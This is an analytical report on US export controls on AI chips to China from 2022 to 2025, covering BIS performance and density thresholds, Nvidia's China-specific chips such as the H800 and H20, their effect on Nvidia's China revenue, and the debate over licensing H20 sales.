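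The H800 was still a large improvement on what Chinese companies already had. Tencent estimated that it would cut the training time for its largest AI system from 11 days to four. By the experts' range, an H100 system would have needed 3.1 to 3.6 days, so the H800 would have given Tencent most of the time savings of an H100. Charlie Chai, an analyst in Shanghai, said that AI companies seemed to find the handicap "relatively small and manageable". Wayne Lam of the research firm CCS Insight had been more pessimistic about the A800 in November 2022, calling its slower link a significant downgrade for data centers that use thousands of chips.

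The best technical evidence comes from DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company that trained its DeepSeek-V3 model on 2,048 H800s. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng et al., 2025) describes how DeepSeek's engineers worked around the slower NVLink, mainly by avoiding tensor parallelism during training. This common method divides each large multiplication among several chips, which must combine their partial results in every layer of the model before any can continue. It creates very heavy traffic between chips inside a server, where the H800's connections are slower.

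DeepSeek divided the model in other ways. It split the layers into 16 consecutive stages on different chips, so each chip passed on its results only at the end of a stage. The model contains many small networks called experts, and each token uses only a few of them. DeepSeek spread the experts over 64 chips in eight servers and scheduled the work so that some calculations ran while data for others was in transit. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), this overlap could completely hide the time spent sending data between stages and to and from experts.

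But hiding the communication took up as many as 20 of the H800's 132 streaming multiprocessors, the blocks that hold its arithmetic units, during training. That left up to 15% of them unavailable for the model's own calculations. The export rule doesn't account for all of this loss, because much of the work consisted of passing data between InfiniBand and NVLink, which an H100 cluster would have needed too. DeepSeek's engineers also limited each token to experts in at most four servers, mainly to reduce traffic on InfiniBand, which the H800's changes had not slowed.

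Zhao and colleagues do not compare their results with the same training run on H100s, so the actual penalty is unknown. Their account suggests that a very capable team could avoid most of it with extra engineering work. A weaker team using standard software would probably have lost more time, perhaps about the 10% to 30% that the experts told Reuters to expect.

The October 2022 rule could also have limited the size of a cluster. It required a license for many items bound for a Chinese supercomputer. The rule defined a supercomputer as a system capable of at least 100 petaflops (100 quadrillion operations per second) in 64-bit arithmetic, or 200 in 32-bit, within 41,600 cubic feet. At the H100's full 64-bit speed of 67 trillion operations per second, about 1,500 chips would have reached the 64-bit threshold. This is a likely reason Nvidia reduced 64-bit speed on the H800. The reduction did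 little harm to AI developers, who mostly use numbers with fewer bits. The 32-bit limit would still have applied at about 3,000 chips.

DeepSeek's network design could have connected 16,384 accelerators, but Zhao and colleagues write that "policy and regulatory constraints" held the number to just over 2,000. They do not name the constraints. The supercomputer provision may have been one of them, but the October 2023 rule that cut off H800 sales is at least as likely.

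### What Nvidia sold in China up to October 2023

For the year after October 2022, the A100, the H100 and servers containing them needed licenses that BIS would normally refuse. Lenovo Press' *ThinkSystem NVIDIA H100 PCIe Gen5 GPU* lists the H100 as unavailable in China, Hong Kong and Macau and directs customers there to the H800. Nvidia could freely sell ordinary commercial customers the A800, the H800 and weaker accelerators, including inference cards such as the L4. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that none of Nvidia's pre-2019 data-center GPUs reached the limits either.

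Nvidia avoided most of the $400 million loss. Kress told investors in November 2022 that sales of alternative products in China had "largely offset" the effect of the restrictions in the quarter that ended on October 30. Nvidia's total revenue from China still fell to $1.15 billion that quarter, from an average of $1.84 billion in the previous two, but that total includes gaming chips, and the company's worldwide gaming revenue had fallen by half in a year.

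Nvidia also took $702 million in inventory charges, which Kress attributed largely to lower data-center demand in China. She did not blame the controls, though some of the unsold stock may have been chips that Chinese customers wanted but could no longer buy.

Sales then recovered. In the nine months to October 29, 2023, Nvidia reported $8.36 billion in revenue from China, including Hong Kong, up 73% from $4.83 billion in the same months of 2022. Of that, $4.03 billion came in the last three months, three and a half times as much as a year earlier. A full year under the rule also includes the quarter from November 2022 to January 2023, when Nvidia's worldwide revenue was $6.05 billion. If 15% to 20% of that came from China, its revenue from China for the full year was between $9 billion and $10 billion.

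These figures cover all of Nvidia's products and are based on billing address, so accelerators that a Chinese company bought through a server maker in Taiwan could count as Taiwanese revenue. But AI chips must account for much of the growth. Fortune (2024) reports that China provided as much as a quarter of Nvidia's data-center revenue before the October 2023 rule. A quarter of the $14.5 billion in data-center revenue for the three months to October 2023 would be $3.6 billion, which fits within the $4.03 billion total for China.

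Nvidia's revenue from the rest of the world grew faster, by 89% over the same nine months, so China's share of the company's revenue fell from 23% to 21.5%. That share had been 26% in the year to January 2022, according to TechNode (2022). The 2022 rule may have contributed to this decline, but so may weak demand in China in 2022 and the surge in AI spending by American cloud companies in 2023.

A year after the first controls, Chinese customers were still buying Nvidia's accelerators in very large numbers and had few comparable alternatives. In its report for the spring of 2023, Nvidia had already warned investors that these customers might reject its China-specific chips, buy from competitors or develop their own.

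## The 2023 limit on total performance and density

On October 17, 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced that it was dropping the interconnect test from 3A090. Slower links had exempted the A800 and H800 from the 2022 version. BIS explained in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) that some chips outside the old limits offered "nearly comparable AI model training capability". Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) takes these to be the chips Nvidia had designed for China.

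Under the new rule, a data-center chip with enough computing speed needed a license however slow its links were. If BIS had instead kept the interconnect test and lowered its limit, Nvidia could have slowed the links again, and engineers as capable as DeepSeek's could have worked around much of the loss. (In a reply to public comments in the same document as the rule, BIS said it had retained the interconnect test, but the revised entry contains no such test.) The change also eased one restriction on Nvidia, which could now make the links as fast as it liked on chips that met the new limits.

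### The two measures

The rule defines total processing performance as:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the chip's peak rate of multiply-accumulate computations, in trillions per second. Each computation multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a third. Data sheets conventionally count this as two operations, so the formula multiplies by 2. The bit length is that of the longer input to the multiplication. The exporter adds up the scores of all the chip's processing units. As under the 2022 rule, the score uses whichever bit length gives the highest result and excludes the advertised doubling for skipping zeros.

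The total performance measure is mostly the 2022 speed score with firmer definitions. Companies had complained that the earlier rule did not define an "operation" and that the industry had no consistent definition either. The main limit stayed at 4,800.

The second measure was new:

Performance density = TPP ÷ applicable die area in square millimeters

A die is the piece of silicon that holds a chip's circuits. The applicable area includes every logic die made with non-planar transistors, which in practice means processes of about 16 nanometers or below. According to CSET, Kendler told a November 2023 briefing that the whole logic die counts, including its caches, but separate memory stacks do not. Adding high-bandwidth memory to a package therefore does not lower its density.

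BIS added density to stop buyers from replacing one restricted chip with several smaller ones. Suppose Nvidia had divided the H100 into four equal chips. Each would have had a TPP of about 3,960, below the 4,800 limit, and the four together could have done the same arithmetic as the original. But each would also have had a quarter of the area, so its density would have stayed at about 19.4, and a density limit would still have covered it.

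Lowering the TPP limit would also have covered small chips, but CSET points out that it would have covered old data-center chips and gaming chips too, which the government did not want to control. Nvidia's V100, from 2017, has a TPP of about 2,000 on a die of 815 square millimeters, a density of about 2.5. The L4, from 2023, is about as fast, with a TPP of about 1,940, but its die is only 295 square millimeters, so its density is 6.6. It also uses about a quarter of the V100's power. A buyer who wanted to assemble a large system from small chips would much prefer the L4, and the rule restricts the L4 but not the V100.

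Companies also could not avoid the limits by dividing a design within one product. CSET explains that exporters must calculate both measures at the highest level of integration, up to a circuit board, so several small dies in one package count together, as do separate packages on one board.

### The two tiers

The revised 3A090 had an upper tier, for which exporters needed a regular license, and a lower tier, for which they could try a quicker notification procedure. A data-center chip was in the upper tier, 3A090.a, if it had either:

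- a TPP of 4,800 or more
- a TPP of 1,600 or more and a performance density of 5.92 or more.

It was in the lower tier, 3A090.b, if it had either:

- a TPP of at least 2,400 but less than 4,800, and a density of at least 1.6 but less than 5.92
- a TPP of 1,600 or more, and a density of at least 3.2 but less than 5.92.

The 5.92 density limit corresponds to a chip with a total performance score of 4,800 and a die area of 811 square millimeters, about the size of Nvidia's largest dies at the time. The density test in effect scaled the 4,800 limit down for smaller chips in proportion to their area.

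For a chip with a single die, the lower tier halved the computing speed that Nvidia could sell without asking the government. Chipmaking machines can print a die of at most about 858 square millimeters. At that size, a chip with a TPP of 2,400 has a density of 2.8, well above the lower tier's threshold of 1.6. A faster chip could stay outside both tiers only by spreading the arithmetic over more than 1,500 square millimeters of silicon, which would take at least two very large dies. That is possible but expensive, so the practical ceiling was a TPP just under 2,400, about 15% of the H800's.

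Chips not "designed or marketed for use in datacenters" faced looser rules. Those with a TPP below 4,800 were exempt whatever their density, and those above it were eligible for the notification procedure. The bureau wanted to keep the density limits from covering more and more gaming chips as manufacturing improved.

### The notification route

The procedure's formal name was License Exception Notified Advanced Computing (NAC). An exporter with a written purchase order from China had to notify BIS before the first shipment. BIS and other agencies then had 25 calendar days to decide whether the sale could go ahead or needed a license. If they did not object, the exporter received a confirmation number for its export filing and did not have to notify BIS again for later shipments under the same order. Sales to military users were ineligible.

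CSET described the notification process as an expedited license and noted that nobody outside the government knew what standard BIS would use to review notifications. Customers couldn't plan a data center around chips that the government might block, and a supplier that had designed a chip for the lower tier could be left with stock it couldn't sell.

There is little sign that the procedure helped Nvidia much in China. The lower tier would have allowed a chip built on the H100's die with a TPP of almost 4,800, twice the speed of anything Nvidia could sell there freely. Nvidia instead designed its new data-center chips for China to stay outside both tiers. It also made a slower version of its RTX 4090 gaming card for China, although the original was eligible for notification. In February 2024 the company told investors that it had received no licenses for restricted products but had "started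 shipping alternatives that don't require a license", according to earnings-call excerpts on CapEdge. A year later it still had no licenses to ship restricted products to China, according to Game Industry Library's summary of its annual report.

### Nvidia's chips under the new limits

On November 9, 2023, about three weeks after the US announced the new rule, Patel, Nishball and Xie (2023) reported in the SemiAnalysis article *Nvidia's New China AI Chips Circumvent US Restrictions* that Nvidia already had samples of three replacement chips, the H20, L20 and L2, and would begin mass production within a month. They had thought the rule "locked down every single loophole conceivable".

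The scores below follow from the chips' specified speeds and die areas, and most are rounded.

| Chip | TPP | Die area (mm²) | Density | Export to China from November 17, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100, H800 | 15,840 | 814 | 19.4 | License |
| A100, A800 | 4,992 | 826 | 6.0 | License |
| L40S | 5,860 | 609 | 9.6 | License |
| L4 | 1,940 | 295 | 6.6 | License |
| L40 | 2,900 | 609 | 4.8 | Notification |
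| RTX 4090 (gaming) | 5,280 | 609 | 8.7 | Notification |
| RTX 4090D (gaming) | 4,710 | 609 | 7.7 | Unrestricted |
| H20 | 2,368 | 814 | 2.9 | Unrestricted |
| L20 | 1,910 | 609 | 3.1 | Unrestricted |
| L2 | 1,540 | 295 | 5.2 | Unrestricted |

The H800 is restricted on TPP alone, at more than three times the limit of 4,800. The L4's TPP is less than half that limit, but the added density test covers it because its TPP is above 1,600 and its density is above 5.92. Nvidia lists both the L4 and the L40S among its upper-tier products in its annual report for the year to January 2025.

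Each of the three new data-center chips sits just below a different limit. The H20 has a density of 2.9, well above 1.6, so it avoids the restrictions only because its TPP is 1.3% below 2,400. The L20 has a smaller die, so at the H20's TPP of 2,368 its density would be 3.9. Nvidia had to slow it further to bring its density just under the limit of 3.2. The L2's die is smaller still, and no useful speed would have brought its density below 3.2, so Nvidia kept its TPP under 1,600, where the density limits do not apply. SemiAnalysis, quoted by Fierce Electronics, called this "perfectly straddling the line".

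The RTX 4090 gaming card uses the same die design as the L40S data-center card and is nearly as fast. Nvidia made the RTX 4090D by disabling about 11% of the RTX 4090's processing cores, which brought the TPP below 4,800. The RTX 4090D didn't need a license because it was a gaming card, though a data-center card with the same TPP and performance density would have needed one. It has no NVLink and only 24 gigabytes of memory, so it would be a poor choice for training a large model, but it can run small ones.

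### Why the H20 suited running models

Nvidia made the H20 from the same die design as the H100 and cut its computing speed by 85%. Other parts of the chip were as good as the H100's or better.

| | H100 | H20 |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit operations per second | about 990 trillion | 148 trillion |
| Memory | 80 GB | 96 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | about 3.4 TB/s | 4.0 TB/s |
| NVLink bandwidth, both directions | 900 GB/s | 900 GB/s |

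The H20's memory figures come from Wccftech (2023), the H100's from an article by Chip Guest, and the NVLink speed from Guru3D. Wccftech lists the H20's speed as 296 trillion operations per second but interprets that figure as including the doubling for skipped zeros, which the export rule excludes. The ordinary 16-bit speed is therefore 148 trillion, and 148 × 16 gives the TPP of 2,368.

The revised 3A090 did not limit memory or interconnect, so Nvidia could give the H20 fast versions of both. The H20's NVLink was more than twice as fast as the H800's. For a model with 60 gigabytes of parameters, the H20's faster memory allows at most 67 tokens per second for a single user, about 18% more than the H100's 57. Patel and colleagues gave a similar advantage, over 20%, for one of the new chips.

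The H20's advantage disappears when enough people use the chip at once. This model has 30 billion parameters and needs about 60 billion operations per token, so the H20 cannot generate more than about 2,470 tokens per second in total. An H100 reaches that rate with about 43 simultaneous users and could reach 16,500 with more. These are theoretical peaks that leave out the data from each user's conversation. After loading the model, the H20 has 36 gigabytes left for that data and the H100 has 20, so with long conversations an H100 may run out of memory before it can use all its extra speed.

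The H20's weakness is clearer with long prompts, because processing them depends mainly on computing speed. A prompt of 10,000 tokens would take the H20 at least 4 seconds and the H100 about 0.6 seconds. An operator that had bought A800s or H800s before the 2023 limit took effect could use those faster chips to process prompts and H20s to generate answers.

The H20 was a much bigger step down for training. DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-V3 on 2,048 H800s. Matching their peak arithmetic performance would take about 13,700 H20s, plus extra servers, electricity and networking. The rule applied to each product separately and set no limit on how many a customer could buy, so this was still allowed, but it was several times more expensive.

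Chinese customers could buy fast chips with slow connections under the 2022 limits, and slow chips with fast connections and fast memory under the 2023 limits. If BIS mainly wanted to obstruct the training of large models, the 2023 rule was far more effective. But it left Nvidia with a competitive product for running models, which was the larger part of the market by IDC's count.

### The early start and the wider reach

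BIS set the new limits to take effect on November 17, 2023. Some companies had asked for longer notice than in 2022, but the bureau replied that a long delay would give Chinese buyers time to stockpile, and it settled on 30 days for most of the rule.

On October 23, the US government told Nvidia that the requirements applied immediately, rather than after 30 days, to products with a TPP of 4,800 or more that were designed or marketed for data centers, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Informed New Chip Export Controls 'Effective Immediately'* (2023). Nvidia named the A100, A800, H100, H800 and L40S as affected products. The week before, Nvidia's *Form 8-K* (2023) had also listed the L40 and RTX 4090 among the products the new rule would cover. Their absence from the later list fits the table above, since the L40 has a TPP well below 4,800 and the RTX 4090 is a gaming card.

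The government didn't publicly explain the change, as far as the news reports show, but stockpiling is a likely reason. According to Fortune (2023), the Wall Street Journal reported that Nvidia had filled its Chinese orders for 2023 and was trying to deliver some of its 2024 orders before the deadline. The orders at risk were worth about $5 billion. Tom's Hardware's *US Govt Speeds Up Export Restrictions for Nvidia's GPUs* notes that companies typically get a few weeks to ship goods that customers have ordered and sometimes paid for.

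The rule also covered more countries. CSET counts 43 besides China, most of them in the Middle East, Africa and Central Asia, and Nvidia named Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Vietnam in its filing. BIS was concerned that Chinese companies could obtain chips through these countries. It would normally approve applications to export to most of them, unless the buyer's headquarters were in China or another country under a US arms embargo. For a Chinese company's subsidiary in a country not on the list, such as Tencent's in Germany, BIS would review applications case by case.

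The new requirements for subsidiaries did not stop Chinese companies from renting restricted chips in foreign data centers. BIS asked for comments on that problem but did not regulate it in this rule. Chinese companies that wanted the best Nvidia chips therefore had a reason to move some of their work abroad, where they could rent them legally.

Some of the measures were aimed at Nvidia's possible replacements. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023) announced that the bureau was adding two Chinese developers of advanced computing chips and their subsidiaries to the Entity List, a list of foreign organizations that US exporters need a license to supply. Chip manufacturers such as TSMC would need a license to ship finished chips to these companies. In the rule, the bureau also told manufacturers to investigate any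 order for a product with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory, because a Chinese customer might be hiding a restricted design.

In a comment to BIS on the 2022 rule, a member of Congress passed on a constituent's warning that foreign products, including Chinese ones, would replace those of American companies. BIS replied that it shared the concern about putting US companies at a disadvantage and intended to keep its controls as focused as possible. The restrictions on Chinese designers could delay such competition, at least from companies that depended on TSMC.

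### Nvidia's China sales in 2024

The 2023 rule affected Nvidia's results immediately, whereas alternative products had largely offset the effect of the 2022 rule. In November 2023, Nvidia warned that its China sales would decline significantly (Fortune, 2023). China then fell to a "mid-single-digit percentage" of data-center revenue in the quarter that ended on January 28, 2024. Nvidia's *CFO Commentary on Fourth Quarter and Fiscal 2024 Results* attributes the decline to US licensing requirements and reports total data-center revenue of $18.4 billion. If "mid-single-digit" means 4% to 6%, sales to China were between $0.7 billion and $1.1 billion. Sales in the previous quarter may have been as high as $3.6 billion, in which case they fell by 70% to 80%.

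The rule did much more damage to Nvidia's position in China than to its total sales. Nvidia's worldwide data-center revenue rose by 27% in the same quarter. Customers elsewhere wanted more chips than the company could make, so it could sell them much of what it would otherwise have sent to China.

The drop was partly due to the gap before the H20 arrived in quantity. Tom's Hardware reported the H20's arrival in early 2024 as the replacement for the H800, and at least one retailer already listed the L20 and L2. Kress expected China's share of data-center revenue to stay about the same in the quarter to April 2024.

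Nvidia's revenue from China, including Hong Kong, then recovered to $17.1 billion in the year to late January 2025, from $10.3 billion the year before. About $6.2 billion came in the first half and $10.9 billion in the second. The second-half average of roughly $5.5 billion a quarter exceeded the $4.03 billion from the last quarter before the new limits. As in earlier years, these totals include gaming and other products and count sales by customers' billing addresses.

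Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in February 2025 that the controls had cut the company's China sales in half, according to Fortune (2025). Sales in dollars did not halve, but China's share of Nvidia's revenue did, from 26% in the year to January 2022 to 13% in the year to January 2025. (Fortune gave the share at the time as about 15%.) The controls do not explain all of that decline, because American cloud companies were increasing their spending so quickly that China's share would probably have fallen anyway.

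If China had kept the 21.5% share of Nvidia's revenue it had in the nine months before the rule, it would have contributed about $28 billion of the company's $130.5 billion total, or $11 billion more than Nvidia reported for China. That difference is a rough upper estimate of the revenue lost there. The real loss was probably smaller, and sales elsewhere made up for at least some of it.

The rule's effect on market share is harder to isolate. IDC put Nvidia's share at up to 86% in 2023 and about 64% in the first half of 2025, and the 2023 rule was in force for most of the time between those counts. Nvidia presumably lost some customers because its product was weaker, but Chinese companies were also making more chips, and the market was growing fast enough for Nvidia's sales and its rivals' sales both to rise.

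Chinese demand for the H20 was still rising in early 2025. The release of a new DeepSeek model reportedly led Chinese companies to buy more H20s, and Fortune (2025) suggests some may also have been stocking up in case the Trump administration tightened the rules. Kress told investors in February that she expected shipments to China to stay at roughly the same percentage unless the regulations changed.

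The list of chips that needed a license grew as Nvidia released new products, and its annual report added the H200, B100, B200 and GB200. The B200 has a total processing performance of about 36,000, roughly 15 times that of the H20, while the H100 has 6.7 times that of the H20. Nvidia could sell Chinese customers the H20, L20, L2, RTX 4090D and older chips such as the V100 without a license. On April 9, 2025, the US government told Nvidia that the H20 now needed one too, according to Nvidia (2025).

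## The 2025 license requirement for the H20

After the license letter of April 9, 2025, Nvidia told investors that it now needed a license to export the H20, and "any other circuits achieving the H20's memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth, or combination thereof", to China, Hong Kong, Macau and other places under a US arms embargo. The requirement also covered sales to companies anywhere in the world whose headquarters or ultimate parent was in one of those places.

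On April 14 officials added that the license requirement would last indefinitely, and Nvidia disclosed it in a filing the next day. The government cited the risk that the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer, according to the filing as quoted in TipRanks' *Nvidia sees Q1 charges of $5.5B due to H20 products*. BIS had restricted exports for such machines since October 2022, so it did not need a new rule. Fortune (2025) reported that the requirement also covered AMD's MI308, and Intel told clients that they would need licenses for some of its accelerators.

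### Limits on memory and interconnect

The 2023 rule had set no limits on memory or interconnect, so Nvidia could sell the H20. Under the April letter, fast memory alone triggered the license requirement, and Nvidia could not avoid it by cutting computing speed further.

The letter also dealt with an inconsistency that the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, had noticed. According to its paper *The H20 Problem*, since December 2024 BIS had controlled high-bandwidth memory sold separately, but not chips with it already attached. A Chinese company that could not buy the memory stacks could still buy an H20 with 96 gigabytes of the same kind of memory.

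The US government did not publish numerical limits. The known figures come from Intel, which told clients that a chip needed a license for China if it had any of the following, according to a Reuters report in The Sun Malaysia:

- a memory bandwidth of 1,400 gigabytes per second or more
- an input and output bandwidth of 1,100 gigabytes per second or more
- a total for the two of 1,700 gigabytes per second or more.

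TrendForce's *Intel Reportedly Faces New U.S. AI Chip Crackdown on China* (2025) gives the same numbers and attributes them to the Financial Times. These limits are much stricter than Nvidia's description of its own letter. A chip with 3,000 gigabytes per second of memory bandwidth would fall short of the H20's 4,000 but exceed Intel's limit more than twice over. Either the two companies received different terms or Nvidia summarized its terms loosely.

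The Reuters report also states that the H20 far exceeds the limits. That is true of its memory bandwidth, which is nearly three times the limit, and of its total bandwidth. Its interconnect bandwidth is probably just under its limit, because NVLink at 900 gigabytes per second and the link to the host computer at 128 add up to 1,028.

Nvidia could still legally sell the L20 and L2 without a license. The L20 has a memory bandwidth of 864 gigabytes per second and the L2 has 300, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's latest regulation-compliant H20 GPU for China has been delayed*, and neither has NVLink. A buyer would need nearly five L20s to match the memory bandwidth of one H20, and would then have to split a large model across cards with slow connections.

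### The write-down and the lost orders

Nvidia first told investors to expect a charge of about $5.5 billion for H20 inventory and for purchases it had already promised its suppliers. Its shares fell almost 7% in after-hours trading. The final charge was $4.5 billion because the company could reuse some of the materials, according to Nvidia's *Form 10-Q* (2025). The charge reduced the quarter's gross margin by about ten percentage points, to 60.5%. Nvidia still made a net profit of $18.8 billion, 26% more than a year earlier.

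The charge covers the cost of unwanted goods but excludes lost sales. Before the letter arrived, Nvidia had sold $4.6 billion of H20s that quarter, about 12% of its data-center revenue for the full quarter. Kress told investors in the *NVDA Q1 2026 Earnings Call* that the government had given Nvidia no grace period to sell its stock and that the company could not ship another $2.5 billion of H20s before the quarter ended on April 27. Nvidia expected to lose about $8.0 billion in H20 sales the next quarter.

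By Nvidia's estimates, the license requirement cost it $10.5 billion in sales by late July. The Institute for Progress estimated the orders from ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent in April at over 1.3 million H20s, worth more than $16 billion, or about $12,300 each. At that price, Nvidia lost sales of about 850,000 cards. Some of the demand may have come from companies stocking up before an expected ban, so sales would not necessarily have continued at the same rate for a full year.

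Kress said in May that the H20 had no market outside China, but Nvidia sold about $650 million of H20s to a customer elsewhere in the following quarter. In Nvidia's *Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2025), she reported that China had fallen to a low-single-digit percentage of data-center revenue. If that means 1% to 3%, Nvidia's data-center sales to China were about $0.4 billion to $1.2 billion that quarter.

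This widens the mismatch between Nvidia's revenue and IDC's count, which implies about 500,000 Nvidia cards per quarter in the second half of 2025. If revenue stayed at that level, each card would have brought in only about $800 to $2,400, which is low even for cheap inference cards. Nvidia may have billed some sales to server makers in other countries. Singapore accounted for 22% of its revenue but is unlikely to be one of them, because Kress said that over 99% of the data-center computing revenue billed there was for US-based customers.

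### The AI Diffusion Rule

When the H20 letter came, companies did not yet have to comply with a much broader regulation, the AI Diffusion Rule. The Biden administration had published it on January 15, 2025, with a compliance date 120 days later. The rule would have required a license to export chips in the upper tier of 3A090, and computers containing them, to any country. It divided countries into three tiers with different terms and put most in the second. Nvidia complained that the licensing scheme would be complex and burdensome. In May the Trump administration announced that it would rescind and replace the rule, and BIS did not enforce it.

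The AI Diffusion Rule would have changed little for Nvidia's direct sales to China. The main chips it targeted, such as the H200 and GB200, already needed licenses for China that BIS would normally refuse. The H20 was outside both tiers of 3A090, so the new worldwide requirement would not have applied to it.

The rule could have affected Chinese companies' access to chips in other countries. A data center in Southeast Asia would have needed US permission to obtain large numbers of Nvidia's best chips to rent to Chinese customers, and smugglers would have had fewer places to buy chips without restrictions. But chips used abroad do not count toward shipments in China, so the decision not to enforce the rule can explain very little of the change in Nvidia's share.

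### Licenses and the 15% agreement

In mid-July 2025, after Huang met President Trump at the White House, Nvidia announced that the government had assured the company it would grant licenses for the H20. The license requirement stayed in force. Kress said that officials began reviewing applications in late July, and by August 27 some Chinese customers had licenses. Nvidia had not yet shipped anything under them.

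The administration attached an unusual condition to the approvals, announcing in August that Nvidia and AMD could sell certain chips to approved Chinese buyers if they gave the US government 15% of the revenue. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent presented the arrangement as a model for other companies that sell sensitive technology, according to Fortune (2025).

The legal basis for the payment was doubtful. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and the 2018 law behind the licensing system forbids the government to charge a fee for considering a license application. A payment that a company must make to get a license looks a lot like a fee, though the government could have argued that Nvidia was paying voluntarily. The payment was also hard to reconcile with the reason for the license requirement, because paying the Treasury does not reduce the risk that H20s will be used in Chinese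 supercomputers.

The government never published a regulation requiring the payment. Kress described it only as an "expectation". Nvidia warned investors that a request for a share of revenue could lead to litigation, raise its costs and help competitors that did not have to pay. At the end of August, Fortune (2025) reported that Nvidia said nothing concrete had come of the plan.

In the end, the government's 15% share of H20 sales involved very little money. Kress had said in August that Nvidia could ship $2 billion to $5 billion of H20s in the quarter to late October if geopolitical problems eased, which would have given the government $300 million to $750 million. By the time of Nvidia's *2026 Annual Report*, total H20 revenue under the licenses was about $60 million, 15% of which is $9 million. At $12,300 each, that is about 5,000 chips, compared with some 370,000 sold in the weeks before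 the April letter.

In November, Kress told investors that "sizable purchase orders never materialized", according to Motley Fool's *Nvidia Q3 2026 Earnings Call Transcript, November 19, 2025 (NVDA)* (2025). She blamed geopolitical issues and growing competition in China. Space Daily reported that Chinese regulators had summoned Nvidia in July over the H20's security. The Chinese government was also discouraging companies from buying the chip. For customers that already had US licenses, the remaining obstacles were mostly in China. Other customers still needed a US license. Nvidia did not disclose how many chips the licenses would have allowed it to ship.

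### Arguments about selling the H20

The Institute for Progress published its case against H20 sales on the day Nvidia disclosed the letter, six days after the government sent it. The institute argued that running models had become an important part of developing them. Developers use existing models to write training data for new ones. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many attempted answers, and the developer adjusts it to favor the better ones. Reasoning models such as DeepSeek's R1 also improve their answers by generating long chains of text before answering. All of this depends on producing tokens quickly, which the institute said the H20 did 20% faster than the H100.

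The H20 loses that advantage when it serves many requests at once, which is possible when a developer is producing training data. But Chinese buyers could not legally get an H100 without a license. Their best domestic alternative was Huawei's 910C, which, according to the institute, had about 60% of the H100's performance at running models. The H20 could therefore be worth buying even if it was much worse than an H100 at some of this work.

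The institute also argued that sales to the three Chinese companies probably broke the existing supercomputer rule. To comply, the companies would have had to split their 1.3 million chips among about 500 data centers, each with fewer than 2,700 H20s. The 2,700 figure seems to be based on the H20's speed in TF32, a reduced-precision format for 32-bit data. At the chip's ordinary 32-bit speed of 44 trillion operations per second, the limit would be about 4,500 chips, and the companies would still have needed nearly 300 data centers.

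A better objection is that the rule counts only the computing power within 41,600 cubic feet, so a company could stay below the limit by spreading its chips through a larger building. The institute also had only indirect evidence of an earlier violation. It calculated that Tencent would have needed at least four months to train its Hunyuan-Large model on a cluster of H20s small enough to comply, but Tencent had not disclosed how long the training took or confirmed which chips it used. The government mentioned only a risk of supercomputer use, but the institute later claimed in an editor's note that officials had found that H20 exports violated the rule.

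Another argument was that every H20 used some of Nvidia's limited manufacturing capacity, which could have produced a better chip for an American buyer. This was a good reason to stop making H20s but a weak reason to block sales of those already finished. Nvidia could reuse only some of the materials and wrote off $4.5 billion because there was so little demand for the rest.

Nvidia's main argument for selling was that the US would gain more by keeping Chinese developers on American technology. Kress said in August that American AI technology could become the world standard if US companies were free to compete, and that every licensed sale would help the US economy. Developers write software for the chips they have, so a company that moves to Huawei has to adapt its programs and may be reluctant to move back. Nvidia also said in its annual report that its absence from China helped competitors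 build up customers and developers to challenge it worldwide.

The Institute for Progress replied that Huawei could not take over the market soon. It estimated that Huawei had enough parts for only about one million 910Cs, partly because the company had relied on chips that TSMC had made for shell companies and on memory bought before the US controls. If so, blocking the H20 would leave Chinese companies short of computing power for a while, even if the guaranteed demand later helped Huawei expand. The disagreement is therefore largely about timing, with the institute worried about the next few years of AI development and Nvidia about who would supply China after that.

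In an August 2025 letter to the Commerce Department, the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025) recommended selling China only chips slightly better than the best it could make in commercially relevant numbers, and limiting its total computing power to 10% of the US level. Officials would update the limits after an annual intelligence assessment. Under this compromise, Chinese developers would still have some reason to use American chips, and the US would keep most of its lead.

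The limits would be difficult to set because officials would have to estimate Huawei's output, the number of smuggled chips and the number already installed, none of which are easy to observe. The plan also assumes that Chinese companies would choose a slightly better American chip, but after April 2025 they had good reason to fear that the US might cut off the supply at any time.

### The RTX Pro 6000D and the B30A

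Nvidia initially planned to weaken the H20 again. In May 2025 it told large Chinese customers to expect a modified version in July, according to a Reuters report cited in TweakTown's *NVIDIA rumored with even-more-cut-down H20 AI GPU for China*. Intel's figures suggest the changes would have had to be severe. With the H20's existing links at 1,028 gigabytes per second, the combined limit of 1,700 would leave less than 672 for memory, about a sixth of the original memory bandwidth. If Nvidia had instead set memory bandwidth just below 1,400, only about 300 would have been left for all the chip's links. There is no sign that Nvidia sold this version, and the government's promise of licenses for the original H20 soon removed much of the reason to make it.

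The RTX Pro 6000D was a more practical replacement. Nvidia built it on Blackwell, the chip design that followed the H100's. *Analysis of Nvidia's China-Specific Cut-Down GPUs*, by Architects' Tech Alliance, also calls the card the B40. It belongs to a line of workstation and server cards that use GDDR, the standard memory in graphics cards, instead of high-bandwidth memory. Nvidia kept the card below the April thresholds and could therefore sell it in China without a license.

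A card exempt from the new license requirement had to have a memory bandwidth below 1,400 gigabytes per second, or at most 35% of the H20's. For a model with 60 gigabytes of parameters, that bandwidth allows at most 23 tokens per second for a single user, compared with 67 on the H20. The 2023 limits still applied, so the card could not make up for its slower memory with much faster arithmetic. It could have up to 62% more memory bandwidth than the L20, which Nvidia could already sell freely, but it would be a poor substitute for the H20.

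Nvidia would have needed a license to sell the B30A, a Blackwell chip, in China. According to Institute for Progress' *Assessing the impacts of exporting the NVIDIA B30A AI chip* (2025), the chip's reported specifications gave it half the performance of the B300, Nvidia's flagship, at half the price. It would have been more than 12 times as powerful as the H20, which would put its total processing performance above 28,000, about six times the 4,800 limit.

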